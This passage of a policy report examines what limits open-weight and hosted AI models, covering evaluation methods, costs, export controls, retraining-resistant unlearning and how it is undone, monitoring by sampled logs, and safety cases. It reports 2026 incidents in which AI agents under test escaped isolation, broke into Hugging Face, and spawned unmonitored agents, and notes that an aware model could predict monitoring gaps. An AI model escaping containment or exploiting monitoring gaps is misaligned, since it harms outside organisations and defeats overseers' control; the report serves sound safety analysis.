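Wallace and colleagues also tested whether using more computing power when the model answers would help. They had it answer each question several times independently and took the most common answer. Increasing the number of answers did not improve scores on either of the two biology tests they tried, Tacit Knowledge and troubleshooting.

This null result is narrower than it may appear. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability *p* on each attempt. With an odd number of attempts *k*, the chance that the majority is right is

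Σ C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*), summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* attempts out of *k*. With eleven attempts, voting raises the chance of success from 60% to about 75% on a question where *p* is 0.6. On a question where *p* is 0.4, it lowers the chance from 40% to about 25%. If a test had equal numbers of these two kinds of question, the average score would stay at 50% however many votes the evaluator added.

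An attacker who can check each attempt needs only one success, not a majority. With *p* at 0.4, the chance that at least one of eleven attempts succeeds is over 99%. The study's result is therefore good evidence that voting doesn't help with these biology questions, where a novice may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It provides little evidence about hacking, where attackers usually can check, or about spending the extra tokens on one longer attempt.

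### How far the results extend

The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. Some of gpt-oss's lead may have come from its extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much of an advance it was. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added only a little to existing risk, a kind of claim discussed in a later section. But the unequal treatment also means that the study doesn't establish how dangerous the other models were.

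The comparison also dated quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests don't include them.

Most criminals and companies couldn't spend more than a seven-figure budget, but some governments might, and the study can't rule out a better method at the same cost. The tuned model's scores are a lower bound on *c*(*m*, *a*), like any other test result, though they are much more informative than the released version's scores. Fine-tuning may not add equally little to other models. The researchers expected targeted improvements and no dramatic shift in general ability because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so a model with less of that training might gain more.

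The tests are also indirect measures of danger. The biology tests mostly consist of harmless questions about laboratory work, and answering them is easier than doing the work. The cybersecurity tests included five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, all simpler than a real company's systems. OpenAI regards poor results on such tests as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills for autonomous attacks, but good results would not prove that it has reached the High level. That suits a claim of inability, which relies on poor results.

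Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, and it did not publish the tuned weights or the training details, since either would have helped an attacker. SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible, but an independent team would need a large budget and much of the same expertise to confirm the worst case.

The study applies only to gpt-oss. The developer of a newer open-weight model would have to repeat it with its own weights, current training methods and current rival models. AISI's 2026 cyber tests are not a substitute, because AISI did not train the open-weight models further before testing them. OpenAI plans to shut down o3, the study's main standard of comparison, on December 11, 2026, but people can keep training their copies of gpt-oss after that.

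## What still limits a model after its weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use it, but users still face some limits. They need hardware and money, and licences, hosting companies and export controls restrict some of them. Each of these limits on use affects only some people, often only for a while. A model may also lack dangerous knowledge because its developer kept that knowledge out of its training. Every downloaded copy has the same gap, although users may find ways to fill it.

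### Memory and rented servers

Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its blocks of parameters for each token. It uses 16 of 896 blocks, plus some parts that every token uses, for a total of 104 billion parameters per token. But the blocks it uses change from token to token, so a server has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory to run at full speed.

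At 4 bits per parameter, as the cloud platform Northflank calculated before the release, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes (TB). A laptop with 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory could hold about 1% of them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, but Northflank treats this as advice for production use and not as a minimum. According to AMD, a single server with eight of its MI355X chips is enough. Together they have about 2.5 TB of memory, which leaves roughly 1 TB for conversation histories and other working data.

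Someone with less memory could keep the weights on a disk and read them as needed, but the model would run very slowly. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, which take up about 52 GB. At a disk speed of 7 GB a second, reading them would take more than seven seconds per token, or nearly three months for a million tokens.

Few people can afford a server with enough memory to run Kimi K3. Vast.ai, a company that rents out AI chips, says in its guide *Kimi K3* that owning one is too expensive for many teams. They can rent a server and pay only for the time they use, or pay by the token to use a model that another company runs. The memory requirement therefore prevents most people from running K3 on their own computers, but not from using it.

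Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the software must also store information about how to adjust each parameter it trains. Users can reduce the extra memory needed by training only a small subset of the parameters, and they can rent the extra hardware.

### What $1,000 buys

Money limits how many times a user can run the model. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its simulated corporate network attack at July 2026 prices:

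| Model | Cost of one run | Complete runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (hosted) | about $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | about $1.19 | 840 |

These figures use each model developer's advertised prices for its own service. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' services and warns that real costs may vary. Running the weights on a rented server could also cost more or less, depending on how much of the server's capacity the user uses.

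An attacker would not necessarily gain more from the 840 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro than from the 21 of GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro got less far on this attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already well behind the best models. V4-Pro is better value on short tasks. Where it and Opus 4.5 both succeeded every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

A budget for repeated attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, in a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker whose budget covers 21 independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is very weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also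 had no defenders, so a failed attempt only used up tokens. On a real network, it might alert the victim and make the next attempt harder.

The same sum will buy more runs if prices fall. Suppose a run costs *P* dollars today and the price halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a budget of *B* dollars buys

*N*(*t*) = (*B* ÷ *P*) × 2^(*t*/*h*).

If the cost of a run halved every year, a rate invented for illustration, $1,000 would buy 21 complete runs of GLM-5.2 now, 43 in a year and 173 in three years. The increase would come from cheaper or faster hardware and software running the same weights.

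AISI's comparison gives some idea of how quickly the price of a given ability can fall. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older, for a little over half the price. But the models come from different companies, which may charge more or less than the models cost to run, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the cost of running one set of weights falls.

A developer who argues that a dangerous task is too expensive therefore has to say how long it will stay that way. With the one-year halving time, an attack that costs $50,000 in tokens today would cost $6,250 in three years. Costs fall for hosted models too, but their providers can raise prices, lower quotas or withdraw the model.

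### Hosting companies and licences

A model like K3 is so large that most users depend on someone else's hardware to run it, which gives hosting companies some influence. A company that serves the model through an API can apply account limits and safeguards to its own customers. One that only rents out servers knows who pays and for how many hours, but it has less control because the customer installs the software and requests to the model can stay on the rented machine.

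Developers can use licences to influence hosting companies. K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, but companies above a certain size that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require identity checks or usage caps, and it would have some chance of enforcing them, since such companies advertise what they sell. The licence doesn't require an agreement for internal use, which it defines as use that doesn't give third parties access to the software, its outputs or its capabilities. A group that runs K3 privately on a rented server therefore doesn't need one.

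Some developers reserve even less control. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard and very permissive software licence. Even when a licence prohibits harmful uses, the developer may be unable to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

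Governments could put more pressure on hosts than developers can. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has considered an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. A liability order might remove the most convenient services for American users, but foreign companies could still serve the models, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run them.

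### Export controls

In June 2026, the US government was able to cut off all customers' access to two hosted models because their developer, Anthropic, still held the weights. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable came back on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

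Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can no longer switch off the existing copies, but it can try to stop the next release or restrict the chips that people need to run the weights.

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on advanced AI technology that could limit model releases. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would cover models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten. Access through an API would remain unrestricted. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

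The draft wouldn't necessarily end open releases. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* reports that widely adopted open-weight models would get "automatic licensing", a formality meant to be quick. The column argues that little changes for exporters now, but that Beijing could later slow or stop transfers whenever it chose. Exporters already have to register before they license covered technology abroad or transfer its ownership, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), although it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. None of these rules can retrieve the weights of K3, which Moonshot published months earlier.

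A January 2025 US rule, since rescinded, controlled the export of model weights but exempted published ones. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive published model. An open release trained with enough compute would therefore have freed some closed models from control as well.

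The newest US controls concern chips. Companies headquartered in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centers in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict these rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says exporters will need a license to supply a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

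The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An MI355X performs about 10,100 trillion four-bit operations per second, so its total is about 40,000. The threshold therefore equals about 300 of these chips, or 37 servers of the kind that can run K3.

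A single server is far below that threshold, but the threshold counts everything that such companies rent at one data center, so a small customer could still lose access because of what others rent there. The rule also doesn't cover an attacker whose company has its headquarters elsewhere, or one who rents from a data center that doesn't use controlled chips. It is more likely to affect Chinese developers that need hundreds or thousands of chips to train their next model. It could therefore slow future open-weight releases but have little effect on the use of existing ones.

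Even that effect is uncertain. The rule was not yet in force when WilmerHale wrote about it on November 18, and the firm questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and Congress has not passed a bill that would extend those controls to remote access.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

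Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves that knowledge in the model.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, rates filtering the training data as the hardest of today's safeguards for users to remove from a published model (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Some of the alternatives fail within minutes, but the ranking doesn't show how long filtering would hold against a determined user.

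Wallace and colleagues' results for gpt-oss were discouraging, since roughly halving some of its biological data seems to have made little difference to what it knew. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a fact appears in *n* documents, the filter removes each one independently with probability *r*, and the model can learn the fact from any document that remains. The chance that the filter removes the fact completely is

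*r*^*n*.

If *r* is 0.5 and the fact appears in ten documents, the chance of removing all ten is about 0.1%. If *r* is 0.99, the chance rises to 90%, but it falls to 37% if the fact appears in a hundred documents. Real models usually need to see a fact more than once to learn it, so filtering should work somewhat better than these figures suggest. But the calculation shows why the gpt-oss result is weak evidence against a much more thorough filter, and why obscure knowledge is easier to remove than common knowledge.

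A user can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting scientific papers into the prompt, connecting a search tool or fine-tuning the model on the deleted material. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find or that few people have written down. It gives little protection for easily found information, because a capable model may need only to read it. For a safety case, the developer would have to test the filtered model with a search tool, with the relevant documents and after further training.

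Filtering training data is probably less suitable for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer could delete examples of attacks, but a model that understands code well enough to fix bugs can also find bugs that an attacker could exploit. Removing that ability would make the model much less useful to ordinary programmers.

The developer also has to decide before training whether to filter the data. If a company finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, filtering would require training the model again, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge after training.

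### Making weights hard to retrain

Several methods try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model and make it hard to restore. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how long the suppression lasts. They applied the methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, then trained it to recover the knowledge. They measured recovery with WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing scores about 25%.

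Four of the methods gave these results. The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each step of training.

| Method | Score before retraining | After retraining at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | After retraining at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% (120 steps) | 62.1% (about 23 steps) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510 steps) | 63.4% (30 steps) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510 steps) | 61.6% (40 steps) |
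| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510 steps) | 63.8% (about 66 steps) |

TAR's score barely changed after 510 steps of training at the lower learning rate, but it failed after about 66 steps at the higher one. An attacker can try several learning rates and keep the best result, so the most successful attack determines how durable a method is. All four methods failed within 70 steps at the higher rate, which is very little training.

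Rosati and colleagues designed a method, SpecDef, that slows further training without changing the model's answers. As a simplified example, suppose one layer of a model multiplies a signal by 1,000 and an added layer divides it by 1,000. The output stays the same, but a small adjustment to one layer can now have a huge effect on it. Training becomes unstable unless the adjustments are much smaller, and SpecDef can force them to be so small that they no longer have a useful effect.

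The mathematics describes this in terms of curvature, or how sharply the training error bends as the weights change. Let *L* be a bound on the curvature, *d* the distance from the current weights to the best ones, and ε the acceptable remaining error. Under simplifying assumptions, the best standard method needs about

*k* = √(2*Ld*² ÷ ε) − 1

steps. If SpecDef raises *L* by a factor of 10,000, training takes about 100 times as many steps.

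Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defense can use the same mathematics to make a similar change in reverse, adding layers that bring the curvature back down. This restores fast training, and the model grows only in proportion to the number of layers the attacker has to correct. The result covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. They conclude that a stronger defense would have to work in some other way.

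SpecDef may still help users who don't want to remove safeguards, such as a company that could otherwise weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to ordinary work. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. But a developer can't rely on it in an inability claim that covers determined attackers. Bengio and colleagues still list durable removal of dangerous knowledge as a research priority, along with tests of whether retraining can restore it.

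### A hosted trial before release

A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with K3, which it made available on July 16, 2026, promising the weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI ran their joint test before the weights came out. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 did not run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks involving the engine behind the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

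The agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gave it initial access. Moonshot could have used such findings to delay the release or train the model further, but it later published the weights.

A hosted trial can reveal things that a developer's own tests miss. Thousands of customers will try prompts and scaffolds that the developer hadn't thought of, and if the service keeps records, the developer can study the most successful attempts. The developer can also learn how often people try to misuse the model. But some attackers will wait for the weights rather than use a service that could monitor them, and customers can't show what retraining would do unless the developer lets them retrain the model. The hosting arrangement may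 also restrict the testers. CAISI and AISI could run only some of their usual evaluations on K3 because of how it was hosted, which made their estimate of its overall ability less precise.

The length of the trial matters too, because ruling out rare successes takes many attempts. Suppose a developer wants to show that an attacker with $1,000 has less than a 10% chance of completing AISI's simulated attack, at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run. The attacker can afford 21 runs, so the chance of success per run must be below about 0.5%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 600 runs without a success and cost about $28,000. Ten failed runs would be consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Even after 600 failures, the result would apply only to the scaffold and model version tested, and falling prices would soon give the attacker more than 21 attempts.

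Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They also note that the industry has no common standard for this decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This limits what a single developer can achieve by waiting. A delay gives defenders time to use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses, but AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap suggests that another developer may release an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities during a longer delay.

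## How a provider shows that its limits hold

A provider that keeps its weights private still has to show that it enforces its limits. Its evidence has to cover every way of reaching the model, including those that customers never see, and show that nobody can steal the weights.

### Every route to the model

People may reach the same model through the provider's app, its API, another company's cloud platform, or internal tools for staff and contractors. Each route can have its own settings, and another company's platform can have its own terms, as Microsoft's does for fine-tuning OpenAI's models. A provider therefore needs to list every route, including those run by other companies, and test each one by trying to exceed the limit and checking that the request fails.

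Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers and kept the traffic out of every review system. A classifier is a safeguard, but a quota or a tool restriction could be missing from one access route in the same way.

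Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it now considers it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

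A provider's own staff may also use its models without being monitored. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the August document, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other unmonitored agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Colleagues found out because the agent deleted some of their computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic says its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such computers.

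### Logging a breach and noticing it

A spending cap takes effect automatically, but a provider finds breaches of other limits only if a person or program reads the records. Anthropic uses Claude models to read records of staff use, but they read only a sample of some traffic: 25% of exchanges in which the most common coding agents might do something consequential, and 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use.

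Suppose a monitor reads a random share *s* of the records and recognizes a breach with probability *d* whenever it reads part of one. If the breach is spread over *n* records, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *sd*)^*n*.

Even if every sampled call from a breach is recognized, sampling 0.2% of calls has only an 18% chance of catching a breach that takes 100 calls, and an 86% chance of catching one that takes 1,000. Sampling 25% of calls catches a ten-call breach 94% of the time. Sampling therefore works much better against long tasks than short ones. On a route without logging, the sampling rate *s* is zero, so sampling can't catch any breach.

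The formula overestimates the chance of catching anyone who knows how the sampling works, because they can keep to activity that is sampled least. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. Its monitors also raise far too many alarms for people to read, so a second stage filters them. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also discarded most of the real alarms. Researchers then read about 50 records a week.

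A provider can take much longer to detect unauthorized use than to stop it. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes, but the access had been available for several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

### Outside testers

People who set a limit tend to test the workarounds they have already thought of. Outside testers might open new accounts after a ban, use a customer's key from the wrong network, or try to reach a tool the provider has switched off.

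Anthropic lets two government institutes, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, attack its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the company's security. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that AISI finds new jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get past safeguards) much better than Anthropic's other methods do. A METR staff member also looked for ways around the monitoring of staff use and found several new weaknesses, though none as bad as those Anthropic already knew about.

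The value of such a test depends on what the provider lets the testers see. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, although the first warning signs had appeared in May. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not order one for the August report.

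### From evasion time to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work out whether a model's protections are strong enough if, for example, testers need a week to get a dangerous answer out of it. The paper considers a hypothetical assistant that already has dangerous skills. Its developer can't claim that the assistant is unable to help with harm, so the developer argues that its protections keep the expected harm below a threshold. The attackers considered are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

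Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour. Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

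Let *E*(*r*) be the time it takes to evade the protections for *r* requests. An attacker with an unprotected model would make *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. If *p*₀(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days with the unprotected model and *p*₁(*t*) is the chance with the protected one, then

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

In other words, the attacker gets equally far but later. The expected harm per year is

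*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₁(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm that would occur if the assistant didn't exist, and the remainder is what the assistant adds.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year make an attempt, and that only those who get 200 requests answered can succeed, with a 10% chance each. At ten requests a day, getting 200 answers from an unprotected model takes 20 days. If half of the ten people would persist that long, the expected result is 0.5 successes a year. If the protections add 40 days and only one person in ten would persist for all 60, the figure falls to 0.1. If three in ten would persist, it falls only to 0.3, even though the testers' results are the same in both cases.

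The testers measure only *E*(*r*). Experts have to judge how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage they would do and how well they would manage without AI, and also translate the results of capability tests into *p*₀ and *Q*. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is better than none. They want the developer to choose values that overstate the risk, although they warn that overstating it too much would produce false alarms.

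The model also assumes that the assistant changes only time, that attackers gain nothing from extra requests, and that attempts are independent. The last assumption fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, so the study simulates the protections failing suddenly and completely. In its example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a promise to correct problems within one month would be fast enough. Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow for harm that takes only days. A one-month correction period would not have prevented the orthopoxvirus grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour.

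A provider could adapt the method to an affordance limit by measuring how much time and money testers need to obtain, say, 30 million tokens despite a quota. Real bans can supply some of the data. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days, so a developer that assumed a ban would delay an organized group by months would overstate its protection.

### Keeping the weights secure

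A thief who copies the weights escapes every limit, and the provider can't undo the theft. The example safety case addresses this risk with a single line of evidence, which is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That may be reasonable when the attackers are novices, but it needs much more support for a model that foreign governments would like to have.

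Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Blocking traffic helps because weights are large. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would take about three hours at one gigabit per second but about 130 days at one megabit per second, which gives the provider far longer to notice.

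How much a safety case can claim depends on which weight thieves the provider is prepared for. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still protects its weights to a standard it calls ASL-3, and treats nation-states as out of scope. A safety case based on this standard can count on hosted limits against ordinary criminals. But the developer would have to assess the model as if it had published the weights when the threat is a government that could steal them. Anthropic now also worries about its own models breaking out of its systems, and the tests of 2026 made that risk much less hypothetical.

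### Models that crossed their boundaries in 2026

During 2026, models under test or in training at several organizations acted outside the limits meant to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. Anthropic disclosed three others on July 30, and on August 4 AISI reported one from its own testing.

| Setting | Declared limit | How the failure came to light | What changed |
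|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs and cyber tests, May to July | No internet access and, in many environments, no contact between agents | Security alert on July 19 | Stronger isolation, tighter access to the internet and to weights, more monitoring of models' reasoning |
| Tests of Claude models in another company's environment, from April | No internet access | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, begun on July 23 | Isolation checks before every test, explicit boundaries in the prompt, monitors that can stop a run |
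| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Internet access allowed, but only for authorized actions | AISI's own report | For tests that need the internet, Anthropic first assesses with the testers whether they can detect and halt runs that go out of scope |

These failures all happened during testing, not on a customer API. The models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and OpenAI says its incident didn't affect customer data or products. But the models did harm outsiders by getting into other organizations' real systems. The cases are indirect evidence about hosted services, but they show that a developer can be wrong for months about whether a model is isolated.

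Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The company dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, and one of its teams saw examples within days. The leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't know what those examples meant. The alert that led to a full investigation came 54 days after the first access.

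Anthropic took longer, roughly three months according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The letter also states that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. If each of the three incidents was a single run, a 5% sample would have had a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic also says that its audits before release gave no warning of such serious misbehavior. It has since added a test in which the environment is faulty and the task has no legitimate solution.

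OpenAI's findings suggest why such a test is useful. Of the tasks its agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents most involved had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. The same isolation might well have passed a check that used easy tasks and low reasoning effort. The agents also shared discoveries between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, so the token budget for one run no longer limited the computing power used to reach its result.

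### What should trigger a fresh assessment

A safety case holds only for a stated environment, and a provider changes that environment whenever it raises a cap or adds a tool. Suppose the provider has shown that *c*(*m*, *a*) stays below the danger level for every *a* in the declared envelope *E*, and now wants to offer a new set of affordances, *E*′. If everything in *E*′ was already in *E*, for example because the provider only lowered a cap, the earlier claim still holds. If *E*′ contains anything new, the provider has no evidence for that part and should test it before customers get it.

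| Change | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| Higher effort ceiling, longer outputs or larger quota | Capability at the new ceiling, and whether isolation still holds there |
| New tool or context-management feature | Capability with the new feature and all the existing ones together |
| New cloud platform, reseller, or route for staff or contractors | Limits, logging and monitoring on that route |
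| Fine-tuning opened to more models or customers | The most dangerous version that customers could train |
| New version of the model | The whole case |
| Breach, published jailbreak or much better outside scaffold | Whether the earlier claim was true, and whether to restrict access in the meantime |
| Signs that someone has copied the weights | The model as an open-weight release |

The provider decides when to make most of these changes, so it can finish the assessment first, but it can't choose when a breach or jailbreak happens. In those cases, the time to notice the problem plus the time to fix it has to be shorter than the time the risk takes to pass the threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold and the fix takes one, so the developer has two months to notice. OpenAI's 54 days would just fit, Anthropic's three months would not, and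 the contractor platforms went eleven months without classifiers. Those failures were of different kinds, and a published jailbreak might attract attention sooner, but a safety case that relies on quick correction also needs evidence of quick detection.

Regular reports help but can't replace these triggers. Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, six months after the first, and it covers only the period up to July 15. The incidents prompted Anthropic to reassess its risk ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect its uncertainty.

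A provider may also change the danger threshold itself. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could significantly help people who might build them. It now covers AI that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but it means a model can fall below the threshold without having become any less capable. A provider that changes a threshold should therefore publish the result under the old one too.

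## Which capability claims each form of release can support

Evidence that a provider's limits work is relevant only if its safety case depends on them. Suppose a company has trained a model that might be able to break into a well-defended corporate network. The company can make one of three claims. In a full inability claim, it argues that the model can't carry out the attack under any realistic use. In a conditional inability claim, it argues only that the model can't do so within declared limits, such as at most 2.5 million tokens per task and no fine-tuning. In a safeguard claim, it accepts that the model may be capable of the attack and argues that refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans will stop people from using it that way.

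### What would disprove each claim

If a tester completes the attack with 50 million tokens, the full inability claim is false. The conditional claim could still be true, because the tester used more tokens than it allows. A success with 2 million tokens, which is within that limit, would disprove both claims. Neither result would disprove the safeguard claim if the tester had switched the safeguards off. That claim is false if someone gets the same help from the model while the safeguards are running.

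Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 framework for safety cases, use slightly different categories. They count a model as unable to cause a catastrophe only if it would still be too weak to do so after an open release with every restriction removed. They use "control argument" for any argument that relies on the developer's restrictions, such as an isolated computer or a program that monitors the model's output. Goemans and colleagues make much the same distinction between inability and control. By these definitions, a conditional inability claim is a control argument.

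A conditional claim should be kept separate from a safeguard claim because the developer needs different evidence for each. To support a conditional claim, the developer tests what the model can do within the limit and shows that the limit holds. Neither step requires recognizing harmful requests. For a safeguard claim, the developer has to estimate how long determined people would take to get past the protections and how many would keep trying.

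Both claims depend on keeping the weights secure. Clymer and colleagues treat weight security as a prerequisite for control arguments and for trustworthiness arguments, in which the developer shows that a model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm. A developer that publishes the weights cannot meet this prerequisite.

| Claim | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Full inability | Possible if the model is far enough from the danger level | Possible, but the developer can't withdraw the model if the claim proves wrong |
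| Conditional inability | Possible if the provider can enforce the envelope | Not possible for limits that the user controls |
| Safeguards prevent harm | Possible while the weights and the protections are secure | Not possible for protections that users can remove |

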